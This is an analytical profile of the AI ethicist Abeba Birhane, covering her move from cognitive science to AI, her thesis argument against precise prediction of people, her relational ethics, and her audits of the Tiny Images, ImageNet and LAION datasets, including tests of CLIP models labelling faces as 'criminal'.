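# Abeba Birhane's path from cognitive science to AI auditing

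## From cognitive science to AI: the career and its starting ideas

Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who works in Ireland and investigates the harm AI systems do. Birhane is best known for auditing training datasets, which means systematically examining the labelled or captioned examples from which a model learns. In 2020 Birhane and Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at a Silicon Valley privacy start-up, found racist and misogynistic labels in 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the institute withdrew it.

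Birhane later appeared on Time magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI, advised the UN Secretary-General and took a seat on the Irish Government's AI Advisory Council, according to *Global influence in the mission for accountability in AI* by Research Ireland, the Irish state's research funder. Since November 2024 Birhane has led the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and is also an assistant professor of AI there, according to Responsible AI UK's *Dr Abeba Birhane*. Accountability here means that those who build or deploy AI must answer for its effects and face consequences when it does harm.

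### The career in dates

Birhane started out in physics in Ethiopia. After moving to Ireland, Birhane decided to start again from scratch because getting the Ethiopian qualification recognised would have taken so much paperwork and so many exams, according to a 2020 Irish Times interview, *Getting to the heart of machine learning and complex humans*. Birhane then studied psychology and philosophy, followed by a master's in cognitive science at University College Dublin, completed in 2015. The master's combined neuroscience, philosophy, anthropology and computer science, and its students built computational models of mental faculties, which gave Birhane some practice in modelling the mind before criticising other people's models of it.

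Birhane's PhD was also in cognitive science at University College Dublin. Birhane submitted the thesis, *Automating Ambiguity*, in October 2021. University College Dublin's February 2022 profile, *Anything that can be used against you will be used against you*, dates the defence to December 2021. A few later biographies, including Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Abeba Birhane*, date the PhD to 2022, most likely because the university conferred the degree some time after the defence, though it could be a mistake.

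Birhane also interned at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, during the PhD. On a personal web page from the final year of the doctorate, Birhane reported working full time as a research scientist intern with DeepMind's Ethics Research team while writing the thesis, which puts the internship in or close to 2021. An MIT Technology Review speaker page, wrongly titled *Elana Baker* but containing Birhane's biography, also describes Birhane as a PhD candidate interning with the ethics team.

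Birhane's first long appointment after the thesis was with the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit parent of the company that makes the Firefox browser. On 1 March 2022, Mozilla's *Seven New Senior Fellows Selected to Help Fuel the Movement* announced the foundation's first group of Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI. Birhane was one of six and planned to audit widely used datasets. Fellowships could last up to two years. Shandukani Mulaudzi reported in a profile for the foundation that Birhane's ended in May 2023, after fifteen months, and Birhane stayed on as a consultant. By 2024 Birhane was a senior adviser in AI accountability, the title given in the Associated Press' *AI industry is influencing the world*.

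During these years Birhane also taught part-time, first at University College Dublin and then at Trinity. The lab opened on 28 November 2024, the date on Trinity College Dublin's *The AI Accountability Lab* (2024). Birhane was then a research fellow in ADAPT, a research centre within Trinity's School of Computer Science and Statistics.

### How the doctoral project changed

Birhane's PhD began under a different title and supervisor. An early University College Dublin profile page, *Abeba Birhane*, lists the thesis as "Personhood and technology: Towards a Relational Ethics", with Fred Cummins as supervisor and cognitive science as the research group. Birhane aimed to work out how technologies that run through personal, social, political and economic life shape what it means to be a person. The tools Birhane listed were all theoretical: embodied cognitive science, complexity science, the philosophy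 of technology, critical data studies (which looks at the politics of collecting and using data) and dialogism, which holds that people become who they are in exchange with others. Technology was therefore part of the project from an early stage, but the plan did not include opening a dataset and counting what was in it.

Anthony Ventresque supervised the finished thesis, "Automating Ambiguity: Challenges and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence". The handover from Cummins seems to have been gradual, as Birhane published with both men in 2019. "Algorithmic injustices: Towards a relational ethics", written with Cummins, won the best paper award from Black in AI, a group for Black researchers in the field, at that year's NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The paper with Ventresque and Elayne Ruane dealt with the ethics of conversational AI. In the 2020 interview, The Irish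 Times introduced Birhane as a student of the university's Complex Software Lab, so the move out of the cognitive science group had already happened by then. Birhane still thanked Cummins for counsel in the thesis acknowledgements in 2021.

The thesis has three parts, and the new material is in the second. In the first, Birhane sets out the intellectual background and argues that machines cannot precisely predict people. The second contains the audits of two image datasets, a study of the values expressed in one hundred highly cited machine-learning papers, and a critique of applications such as emotion recognition. The third returns to relational ethics, Birhane's framework for judging an AI system by the social relations and power differences it enters, starting with the people it harms most. Half of the thesis's first title became the name of a chapter.

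Birhane lists the thesis's contributions under theoretical, empirical and methodological headings. The empirical heading covers the audits and the study of papers, and the methodological one covers the scheme that Birhane and colleagues devised for labelling values in those papers. Only the theoretical heading would have fitted the project on the early page, and the first title would not have led a reader to expect the middle of the thesis. The headings are only a rough measure of how much had changed, since they are not of equal weight and the theory supplies both the opening argument and the closing framework.

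Birhane's descriptions of the work also changed, but more slowly than the work itself. When the newspaper asked in 2020 how the Tiny Images audit fitted into the PhD, Birhane began with embodied cognitive science and the ambiguity of people, then moved on to the limits of machine learning. By then the audit was public and the dataset had been withdrawn. On a personal page from the final year of the PhD, Birhane was still a "cognitive science PhD researcher", but placed the research at the intersection of complex adaptive systems, machine learning and critical race studies, and no longer used the word "embodied".

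### Three starting ideas

The ideas Birhane brought to AI all oppose a picture of the mind that the thesis traces to René Descartes. Descartes wanted knowledge that nobody could doubt, and looked for it in reason alone, setting aside the senses and emotions as unreliable. In this picture, a person is a self-contained observer who thinks about the world from a distance. Birhane grants that few scholars now hold the view as Descartes put it, but argues that it persists wherever researchers treat intelligence as purely a matter of the brain. In memory research, for example, a psychologist takes someone out of their ordinary life, sits them in a laboratory with flashcards or a screen, and asks them to recall words that often mean nothing to them. Birhane calls the approaches that reject this picture "post-Cartesian".

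**Embodied cognitive science** studies thinking as something a living body does in its surroundings, not as the work of the brain alone. On this view, people perceive affordances, the actions an object offers someone with a particular body and skills, rather than first registering a neutral object and then deciding what to do with it. Birhane's example is a park bench, which is a different thing to a skateboarder, a homeless person and a casual visitor. The skateboarder, with trained balance, might see an edge to slide along, the homeless person a bed for the night, and the visitor somewhere to sit. To explain the difference, a researcher would have to study bodies, habits and circumstances as well as brains.

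The homeless person is a slightly odd example on that list, because poverty rather than bodily skill makes the bench a bed. Embodied cognitive science can in principle account for such facts, but Birhane came to think that its practitioners mostly overlooked them.

**The enactive approach** is closely related but has a stronger claim: living beings bring forth a meaningful world through their own activity and their interactions with others. To keep itself going, a living body must constantly renew the distinction between itself and its environment, and one day it will fail to. Things matter to it because its existence is precarious, and Birhane follows the cognitive scientists Tom Froese and Ezequiel Di Paolo in thinking that this is where meaning comes from. She also borrows a comparison from Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher, that living bodies are more like hurricanes than statues,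 since a statue does nothing to maintain its outline.

The idea also has a social side. De Jaegher and Di Paolo hold that social interactions can shift in mood, aim and intimacy without anyone seeking the change. For example, two friends who meet to settle a practical matter may be quarrelling or confiding in each other an hour later. If De Jaegher and Di Paolo are right, a researcher who studied each friend separately would miss part of what happened, because it arose from their interaction.

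A **complex adaptive system** has many interacting parts, changes with its history, and behaves in ways that are not the sum of its parts. A car engine is complicated, but a mechanic can take it apart, learn what each piece does and predict how the whole will run. In rush-hour traffic, every driver reacts to other drivers, so inspecting a single car won't reveal the jam. People who sat in the jam yesterday also leave earlier today, which moves it. Birhane describes both societies and individual people as complex adaptive systems. In *Changing Computing Cultures with Abeba Birhane*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast from the Mozilla period, Birhane included human intelligence, emotion and social interaction among these systems and concluded that data can never capture them fully.

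Birhane tends to present the three ideas together, but someone could accept some without the others. A person could agree with everything about the park bench and still believe that a computer with enough information about bodies, habits and incomes could predict who will sit, who will skate and who will sleep. The first two ideas add to what a model of a person would have to include. The argument that no model could include enough depends mostly on the third idea, which comes from complexity science and not from the study of the mind.

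### Birhane's accounts of the turn to AI

Birhane has explained the move towards AI several times, and two causes recur. One is dissatisfaction with cognitive science. In C/Change's *What Machine Learning Assumes About the World*, an interview given during the Mozilla fellowship, Birhane recalled starting the PhD with questions about what cognition, persons and emotions are, and an interest in how researchers turn such things into data and models. The embodied approach improved on the traditional one by including social factors. But researchers who saw their work as purely scientific tended to leave out historical inequality and differences of power, as if these had no bearing on how people think. So Birhane turned to Black feminist and decolonial writers, who had studied both in depth.

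Birhane was already making this criticism in the 2021 thesis, writing that post-Cartesian approaches "remain largely unaware of structural oppression and power asymmetries". In Mulaudzi's account, Birhane noticed the neglect of power and history after the focus of the PhD had shifted to AI, but in Birhane's own accounts the frustration came earlier and helped cause the shift. Birhane's accounts are probably more reliable, although people can remember such events in a neater order than they happened.

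The other cause was that cognitive science at University College Dublin sits inside the School of Computer Science, so Birhane worked among people who built machine-learning systems. Birhane told the Associated Press in 2024 that they were doing impressive things and "nobody was paying attention to the data". This seemed strange, since a model's success depends so heavily on its data. Birhane began asking what the datasets contained, which eventually led to auditing them. The complaint about cognitive science explains why Birhane's later work is so concerned with power, but it could easily have led to more theory, so working in the lab better explains the audits.

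Two profiles differ on how far the turn took Birhane out of cognitive science. In the February 2022 profile, two months after the defence, Birhane told University College Dublin that all the "jumping around disciplines" came from curiosity, and added, "in cognitive science, I feel like I have found my home". In a 2026 profile, the MacArthur Foundation, which helps to fund the lab, wrote that Birhane's passion was already moving away from the discipline about halfway through the PhD. Birhane remembers having been "much more interested in critically analyzing and investigating AI systems", work that had immediate consequences for people. The 2022 remark describes how Birhane felt at the time, with the audits already done. The 2026 account is a recollection from several years later, and the part about leaving the discipline is in the foundation's words.

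## The argument that people cannot be precisely predicted

The third chapter of Birhane's thesis contains the theoretical argument behind much of the later work. *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), the version published in the journal *Artificial Life*, argues that people are inherently unpredictable and that machine-learning systems nonetheless sort them and forecast what they will do. Birhane thinks this cannot work precisely and harms people when institutions rely on it. The argument about harm is stronger than the argument about precision, and depends on it less than Birhane suggests.

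### The steps of the argument

Birhane starts from the idea that people are complex adaptive systems. Such systems are open to their surroundings, and their interactions are non-linear, meaning that a small cause can have a large effect and a large cause may have none.

Birhane next draws on Paul Cilliers, a South African philosopher of complexity, who held that "complexity cannot be compressed". A model is normally useful because it is simpler than the thing it represents, as a road map is simpler than the countryside. But if any interaction in a system might affect what the system does next, anything the modeller leaves out might matter. Only a model as complex as the system would be complete, and it would be just as hard to predict. Birhane argues that more data and computing power could not solve this problem, because people are unpredictable in principle.

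Any usable model of a person therefore leaves things out, and somebody has to decide what. Birhane borrows an example in which a portrait, a shop mannequin and a pig are all models of a human being. The portrait is best for remembering a friend, the mannequin for buying clothes and the pig for studying biology, so the choice depends on what the modeller wants. Birhane calls these choices value-laden because a bad one can harm people. A bad choice in modelling a flock of birds leads at worst to a poor understanding of birds, but one in modelling something like "criminality" can ruin the life of a person who gets the label.

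Birhane also argues that models learn from records of the past, including past injustice, and that institutions change what happens next when they act on the models' predictions. Birhane cites Perdomo and colleagues, who call this performative prediction.

According to Birhane, Amazon, for example, trained a hiring tool on CVs it had received over ten years, mostly from men, and dropped it after discovering that it discriminated against women. A CV leaves out nearly everything about how someone works, so the tool had to judge ability by resemblance to earlier applicants. Hiding each applicant's gender would not have reliably prevented the discrimination, because other details, such as the name of a women's college, can reveal it. If Amazon had relied on the tool for years, the women it rejected would never have had the chance to prove it wrong, and the company's later records might have been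 even more male.

Very little of this depends on Cilliers, though. An employer could make the same mistake about perfectly predictable people by training a model on the wrong records. Birhane also calls prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy, which fits hiring better than it fits some of Perdomo's examples, where a prediction can help prevent the predicted event. Drivers who see a forecast of a traffic jam may take another road, and police sent to a predicted crime spot may deter the crime.

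### What the argument rules out

Birhane rules out precise prediction of a specific action, but writes that the chapter is "not an argument to oppose all attempts at predictions". Habits and social conventions keep much of behaviour fairly stable, so a forecaster may be able to predict someone's general tendencies in a particular setting. Birhane also accepts that forecasters rarely need a complete model of anyone. An insurer, for example, can estimate how many of its 10,000 customers will die next year without knowing much about any of them.

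Birhane acknowledges that machine learning deals in probabilities. This is a large concession, because a probability is often all that an institution wants. A bank that knows a borrower has a 90% chance of repaying can set an interest rate without knowing whether that borrower will repay. Her argument has more force against companies that say they can read people's inner states from their voices and faces, because they promise much more.

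Elsewhere in the chapter, Birhane drops the qualification and calls machine classification and prediction of people "futile". Cilliers's point doesn't support this claim. No model captures a person completely, but some may still be useful for prediction, and researchers have to measure how well they predict.

### Predicting children's lives

Birhane relies on one large attempt to measure how predictable people's lives are. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, by Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), reports a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how the same children and their families would fare. The data came from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born in US cities around 2000. The contest data covered 4,242 families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between the child's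 birth and age nine.

The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship, whether it had faced eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They could see the answers for some families and built their models on those. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose answers they had held back, using this measure:

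R² = 1 − (the model's squared error ÷ the squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model with four variables. The team that won on grades, grit and job loss combined three kinds of machine-learning model but did at most 20 percent better than guessing the average, according to *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (2019).

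In summarizing the contest, Birhane mistakenly describes one team of 160 researchers instead of 160 teams. Birhane also slightly overstates the result by saying that no model made an accurate prediction, since Salganik and colleagues wrote that the best predictions were "not very accurate". Neither mistake helps Birhane's case much, and the first, if anything, weakens it, because 160 separate attempts are better evidence than one.

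The pattern of the errors is more interesting than their size. How wrong a prediction was depended strongly on which family it concerned and only weakly on the technique, so the same families tended to surprise everybody. A standard formula helps to show why this matters. If Y is the outcome, X is the information about a family and f(X) is the model's prediction, then:

average squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

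The first term measures how much outcomes vary among families that look identical in the data. No algorithm can remove it without new information. The second measures how far the model's predictions are from the best possible predictions using the same data. Since the choice of technique made so little difference, the first term is probably large. This isn't certain, because 4,242 families is a small sample for 13,000 variables and every team may have missed the same patterns.

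Even a large first term would not prove that people are unpredictable in principle, because better surveys might reduce it. Sara McLanahan, one of the study's authors, told Princeton University (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables, and that it was too early to know which. Missing variables are a practical problem, while luck is closer to what Birhane has in mind, since no questionnaire given at age nine can record an accident at fourteen.

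Some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 carefully selected families from a study spanning several decades. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) suggested that the causes of unpredictability they found may apply broadly. This makes it less likely that the contest's result was a fluke. But Salganik and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion than Birhane does, finding practical limits to prediction "in some settings".

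A model with a low score can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that the contest's R² scores are hard to compare across outcomes, partly because some outcomes were much rarer than others. In the training data, 6% of households had faced eviction, while 21% of caregivers had lost a job. Suppose a model picked out a tenth of all households, and 18% of those went on to face eviction, three times the overall rate. Its R² would be only about 0.03. A charity with money for rent could still use the list, since helping a family that would have managed anyway does little harm. But if a landlord used it to refuse tenants, more than four in five of the families turned away would not have faced eviction.

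### Relational ethics

Birhane's relational ethics is meant for cases like the landlord's, where the accuracy of a forecast settles very little. It began in a workshop paper, Birhane and Cummins's *Algorithmic Injustices* (2019), which called for putting vulnerable groups at the centre and looking beyond technical solutions. Birhane developed it in *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), published in the journal Patterns, and set it out at length in chapter 7 of the thesis.

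Much of the argument comes from Black feminist thought, especially that of Patricia Hill Collins, who distinguishes between knowledge learned at a distance, such as from books, and wisdom gained through experience. Collins thinks that people need this wisdom to recognise and resist oppression. Birhane also draws on ubuntu, a philosophy from sub-Saharan Africa which John Mbiti summed up as "I am because we are", and on De Jaegher's enactive view that knowing, like loving, takes place in a relationship. In *Introduction to GRACE's Discussion of Abeba Birhane's "Algorithmic Injustice"*, Bayrau and Chinganga welcome her use of frameworks that AI ethics has often neglected.

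The eviction list illustrates the framework's four requirements. Developers should start with the people a system harms most. For the list, they would ask tenants who have lost a home or been refused by landlords whether landlords should have such a list at all, before trying to make it fairer. Birhane argues that these people bear most of the harm and can recognise it better than designers, who tend to come from privileged groups. A benefit to the majority would not be enough to justify the list.

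Birhane also wants developers to stop treating bias as merely an error to correct, because correcting it assumes there is one right description of the world to return to. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a case where bias may not be an error. A bank's algorithm grants fewer loans to an ethnic minority, but the gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. Discrimination in schools, housing and work has left members of the minority worse off on these measures and less likely to repay, so the algorithm may be assessing them accurately.

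Birhane would presumably still object, since the bank is adding to an injustice that others began. The paper argues against imposing egalitarian accounts of bias, so two people could agree on every number in the case and still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased. *Five views on the foundations of data science* supports Birhane on the narrower point that no option is neutral, because simply modelling the patterns in the data is also a choice that reflects values.

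The third demand is to put understanding before prediction. For the eviction list, that would mean finding out why certain tenants fall behind before scoring anybody. Rents may have risen, for example, or a local employer may have closed. The interviews by Lundberg and colleagues are close to what Birhane recommends, although the researchers conducted them to explain why predictions fail.

Finally, Birhane asks developers to see machine learning as something that changes society. Birhane's example is job seekers who alter their behaviour to satisfy an automated assessment. Tenants might likewise hide money troubles they would otherwise have asked for help with. If most landlords in a city bought the list, the families on it could also end up in worse housing, which would then count against them.

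None of this settles what a city council should do when the people most at risk disagree. If the council wants to use the list to offer help with rent, some poor tenants will want the money, and others will be more afraid of what else the council might do with their records. Starting from those most harmed doesn't help much, because both groups can reasonably claim to be the most harmed.

St Johns makes a broader version of this objection in *Against Relationality*. St Johns argues that groups have different and competing experiences, so an ethics that depends mainly on lived experience becomes "inextricably relativistic". St Johns adds that the appeal to experience is not tied to any one politics, and gives the example of Ernst Jünger, an opponent of German democracy in the 1920s who wrote about war as an inner experience.

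The best reply to the charge of relativism is in the thesis, where Birhane insists that relational ethics is "not a call to relativism". Ideas of fairness change and should stay open to revision, but the priority given to the people worst affected does not change. Birhane also says the framework isn't a set of rules or tools, and describes ethics as a habit. This answers the charge reasonably well. It doesn't supply a decision procedure, but neither do plenty of sound principles, such as "put patients first" in a hospital, which doesn't determine which patient should get the last bed.

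St Johns is less convincing in claiming that Birhane rejects statistics, which doctors need to show that Black women have the highest rate of pregnancy complications. Birhane cites statistical studies of medical care throughout the thesis, and its middle part contains a lot of counting. A better objection starts from Birhane's concession that some harms may be invisible to designers and communities alike. A woman rejected by hiring software may not know that software rejected her, let alone that it rejected women more often than men. Her experience is real, but someone has to compare rejection rates to find the discrimination.

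### Robot rights and colonization

The thesis also contains doubts about AI itself, which are separate from the argument about prediction. Birhane, writing in October 2021, listed weaknesses such as a lack of common sense, and compared techno-optimists' hopes for superintelligence to the way religious cults look forward to doomsday. AI has since advanced very quickly, especially in mathematics and coding, and the thesis is now a poor guide to what it can do. That progress does not settle whether anyone can predict a person's life. Unlike a theorem, a person can hear a forecast and change course, and even a system that writes excellent proofs has no data on accidents that have not happened yet.

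Birhane also applies her premises about living bodies to robots in a 2020 paper with Jelle van Dijk, "Robot rights? Let's talk about human welfare instead". If things matter only to beings whose existence is precarious, nothing matters to a robot, so it has no interests for rights to protect. Birhane also thinks debates about robots' moral status draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

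An opponent could call this bio-chauvinism, an unjustified preference for carbon over silicon. Birhane replies that a living body, unlike a mere physical object, has to keep itself going. This reply works against today's robots but less well against a future machine that also had to keep itself going. Researchers in artificial life are already trying to build systems that behave like organisms.

An opponent could even use relational ethics to argue that if people become persons through their relationships, a robot that shares someone's life might gain some moral standing too. Birhane could answer that such a relationship is one-sided. The point about human welfare holds either way, but it only justifies giving robot rights less attention, not concluding that robots could never have them.

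In "Algorithmic colonization of Africa", an essay from the same year, Birhane applied the point about value-laden choices to Western technology companies and the systems they bring to the continent. In *Towards decolonising computational sciences*, Birhane and Guest (2020) make the related argument that colonialism in academia no longer takes the form of physical invasion but survives in habits of thought, such as treating white people as the standard human.

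One of their examples is software that sharpens blurred photographs. When they gave it three blurred pictures of Birhane, it returned faces with lighter skin, slimmer noses, thinner lips and straight hair. A blurred picture doesn't contain those details, so the software had to fill them in, presumably from the faces in its training data.

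## Dataset audits during the PhD and the Mozilla fellowship

By 2020, Birhane was also examining training images directly. In *Large datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited Tiny Images and ImageNet, two datasets that computer-vision researchers had used for about a decade. Both contain photographs of people who never agreed to be in the datasets. Birhane then turned to the much larger LAION datasets, first at the end of the PhD and later with Mozilla.

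### Tiny Images and ImageNet

Tiny Images held 79 million pictures under about 76,000 nouns. Its creators took the nouns from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and gathered pictures for each noun from the internet. WordNet includes slurs, as a large dictionary does, and the creators left them in. A dictionary lists slurs to record how some people talk, but using them as photo labels applies them to the people pictured, and a model trained on those labeled photos learns to do the same.

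Prabhu and Birhane counted the pictures under the offensive nouns. The count didn't require software to interpret the pictures, so anyone could repeat it and there was little to dispute.

ImageNet was harder. Its curators had also used WordNet, but they had already reviewed its 2,832 categories of people and planned to remove 1,593 as potentially offensive. Prabhu and Birhane concentrated on a popular subset with about 1.33 million pictures in 1,000 categories, mostly animals and objects. People turn up in these pictures anyway, playing the cello or walking the dog. Face-detection software found 101,070 people in 83,436 pictures, which gives two different rates:

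people per picture = 101,070 ÷ 1,330,000 ≈ 0.076

share of pictures with a detected face = 83,436 ÷ 1,330,000 ≈ 0.063

Prabhu and Birhane give the prevalence of people as 7.6%, meaning 7.6 people for every 100 pictures. The share of pictures with a detected face is lower, at 6.3%, because some pictures show several people.

They also looked for pornography and for pictures taken without the subject's consent. The 1.33 million pictures were too many to go through by hand, so they used a program to score how sexually explicit each one was and averaged the scores within each category. Five categories stood out: bikinis, two kinds of one-piece swimsuit, miniskirts and bras. This left about 7,000 pictures, which five volunteers checked by hand for voyeuristic beach photographs, upskirt photographs, exposed genitals and pornography. All five agreed on 61 pictures, although the audit's summary card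 gives 62.

The 61 pictures show that ImageNet contained such material, but not how common it was. They make up 0.9% of the 7,000, but Prabhu and Birhane chose those five categories because they looked bad. Dividing by 1.33 million instead would assume that the other 995 categories contained nothing of the kind, yet Prabhu and Birhane mention a picture with exposed genitals under "kimono". The picture is a work by the photographer Nobuyoshi Araki, and they use it to show how much depends on context.

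A reliable rate might not have changed the ethical case much. Using face-search websites, Prabhu and Birhane could easily identify women in the pictures, including teachers and medical professionals. One picture is enough to expose a woman to blackmail, and a relational ethicist would start with her rather than with the average picture.

The figures for age and gender are the weakest in the audit. The software counted 73,746 men, with an average age of 33, and 26,840 women, with an average age of 26. Prabhu and Birhane call the gender classifiers they used ethically dubious, and think that guessing gender from appearance is scientifically flawed. They also compared two programs across the 1,000 categories, and found that the programs agreed closely on the number of people (a correlation of 0.97), but less on the balance of men and women (0.72) and on age (0.57). The gap is large enough that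 ImageNet probably does contain more men than women, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

### What the first audit changed

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) withdrew Tiny Images after journalists reported on a draft of the paper. Prabhu and Birhane had recommended the milder step of removing the offensive categories. Birhane later regretted that MIT had withdrawn the dataset instead of improving it. The creators said the pictures were too numerous and, at 32 by 32 pixels, too small for people to check reliably. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could have cleaned up the pictures, though deleting the slurs from the list of labels would have been easy.

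Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't delete existing copies. Kenny Peng and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers were still using other datasets after their creators had withdrawn them. Students and researchers still widely use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small datasets that came from Tiny Images.

In the thesis, Birhane says the audit led to the withdrawal and inspired ImageNet's curators to blur people's faces. Birhane also links the audit to PASS, a new dataset with no people in it. The timing supports the claim about the withdrawal well. The blurring is harder to trace to a single cause, since the curators were already revising their categories and the researchers Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen had published a prominent critique of how ImageNet labelled people.

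### The first LAION audit

In October 2021, the month Birhane submitted the thesis, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe published *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-400M. LAION, a nonprofit, had built the dataset as an open alternative to the private data behind CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. LAION-400M had 414 million pictures, about five times as many as Tiny Images, each with the caption from its web page. No one had checked the pairs by hand. LAION extracted them from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and used CLIP to discard those with a score below 0.3.

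Birhane and colleagues started with LAION's search page, where words such as "aunty", "Nigerian" and even "big" brought up pornography. The search tool might have been at fault, so they also searched the captions. "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, appeared in 34,516 of them. In 34% of these cases, the caption or web address also contained a word from a short list that included "porn", "hot" and "adult", compared with 16% for "nun".

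This is a crude test, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. An advertisement for an adult nun costume or a recipe for a hot desi curry would fail it. LAION's own automatic flags for explicit pictures marked only 164 of the 11,782 suspect "desi" pairs as explicit and 9,327 as unlikely to be explicit. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the flags were unreliable, but some of the disagreement probably comes from the word list.

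Birhane and colleagues' best example of the filter's weakness was a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins, which they gave to CLIP with two captions. The one describing "an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, and the one describing "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. With a cut-off of 0.3, LAION would have discarded the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. Because the captions were invented, the example can't show how often this happened, but it does show that selecting text that matches an image doesn't screen out offensive text and can even favour a stereotype.

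### The Mozilla project

During the Mozilla fellowship, Birhane studied what happens when such a dataset grows. Some researchers expected growth to help because good captions would outweigh bad ones. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested this by comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the 2.32 billion English pairs in a later LAION dataset.

They drew 3.2 million captions at random from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. Pysentimiento, an open-source program trained to detect misogyny and racism, then scored each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. Birhane and colleagues counted a caption as a failure if any of the three scores was above 0.5:

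hate content rate = 100 × failed captions ÷ captions sampled

The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, an increase of about 15%, or about 46 more failed captions in every 100,000. Birhane and colleagues report a more cautious 12% by comparing the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset (0.304%) with the bottom of the margin for the larger one (0.341%).

The larger dataset had a 12% higher rate of hateful content and was more than five times the size of the smaller one, so the estimated number of failed captions rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) understated this increase by wrongly announcing that the larger dataset contained 12% more instances of hateful content.

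The program makes mistakes. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.9 to a caption complaining that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hateful and others an ordinary political headline. Failure rates are so low that if the program wrongly failed just 2 captions in every 1,000, about two-thirds of the failures in LAION-400M would be false alarms.

The comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same program scored both datasets and many of its mistakes should cancel out. The larger dataset also scored worse at every cut-off Birhane and colleagues tried, not just 0.5. They probably found a real difference in the captions, though they recommend repeating the test with other programs.

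### Scale or weak filtering

It is less clear that size caused the difference. A larger sample from the same well-mixed source should contain about the same proportion of any given kind of item. For the proportion to change, the extra items have to come from a different source or be selected less strictly.

Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION may have drawn more heavily on the worse parts of Common Crawl as it expanded, and that its lower CLIP cut-off may also have contributed. LAION reduced the cut-off from 0.3, which it had earlier called the conservative choice, to 0.28. Its files include the CLIP score of every pair, so a researcher could remove the pairs below 0.3 from the larger dataset and measure the rate again. If the difference disappeared, the lower cut-off would explain it. The difference might remain, though, because a stricter cut-off can also favour an offensive caption,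 as in the Collins example.

Birhane could reply that dataset growth and lower standards go together in practice, because a team that wants billions of pictures has a reason to relax its standards. Birhane and colleagues suspect that LAION changed the cut-off to pass five billion. This seems plausible, but it means that growth encourages lower standards without making them inevitable, and a team with enough money could keep its standards high.

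In November, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) provided better evidence on filtering. It tested a newer LAION program that flags explicit pictures, which LAION had reported to be 96% accurate on 3,000 hand-labelled examples. In a sample of LAION-2B-en, about 6% of the flagged pictures had hateful captions, compared with 0.24% of the rest. Removing the flagged pictures would leave about two-thirds of the hateful captions in place, because those captions accompany pictures that look harmless.

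Birhane and colleagues emphasize what the filter missed and recommend checking the text as well as the images. But even this mediocre filter, which checked only images, lowered the rate in the larger dataset from 0.344% to 0.24%. That is below the 0.298% in the unfiltered smaller dataset, so filtering more than offset the increase that came with growing the dataset fivefold.

### How the trained models labelled faces

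For the other half of the Mozilla project, Birhane and colleagues tested models trained on the two datasets. They took the models from OpenCLIP, a public collection of models that work like CLIP, and ran them on photographs of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database. These people had consented, been paid and stated their own race and gender. They all wore the same grey T-shirt and kept a neutral expression.

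For each face, a model had to choose among eight captions of the form "a photo of a criminal". The other seven options were human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief and suspicious person. All but "human being" came from a test that OpenAI had run on CLIP. If c is the similarity between the face and a caption, the probability of caption j is:

p(j) = exp(100 × c(j)) ÷ the sum of exp(100 × c(k)) over all eight captions

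The probabilities have to add up to 1, so a model can't reject all eight captions. The factor of 100 also magnifies small differences. If one caption's similarity is 0.02 higher than another's, that caption becomes about seven times as probable.

The 2023 paper concentrates on the largest model available in both versions. The version trained on LAION-400M labelled 14% of the Black men and 21% of the Black women "criminal". For the version trained on LAION-2B-en, these figures were 77% and 41%. The share of all faces labelled "human being" fell from 19% to 9%. The larger dataset improved the model's accuracy on a standard object-recognition test by only 1.5 percentage points.

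In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues repeated the test on smaller models and found the opposite. The table gives the share of Black men whose faces each model labelled "criminal". The large model's figure of 12% differs slightly from the one in the 2023 paper.

| Model | Parameters | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 89% | 49% |
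| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 99% | 80% |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 12% | 77% |

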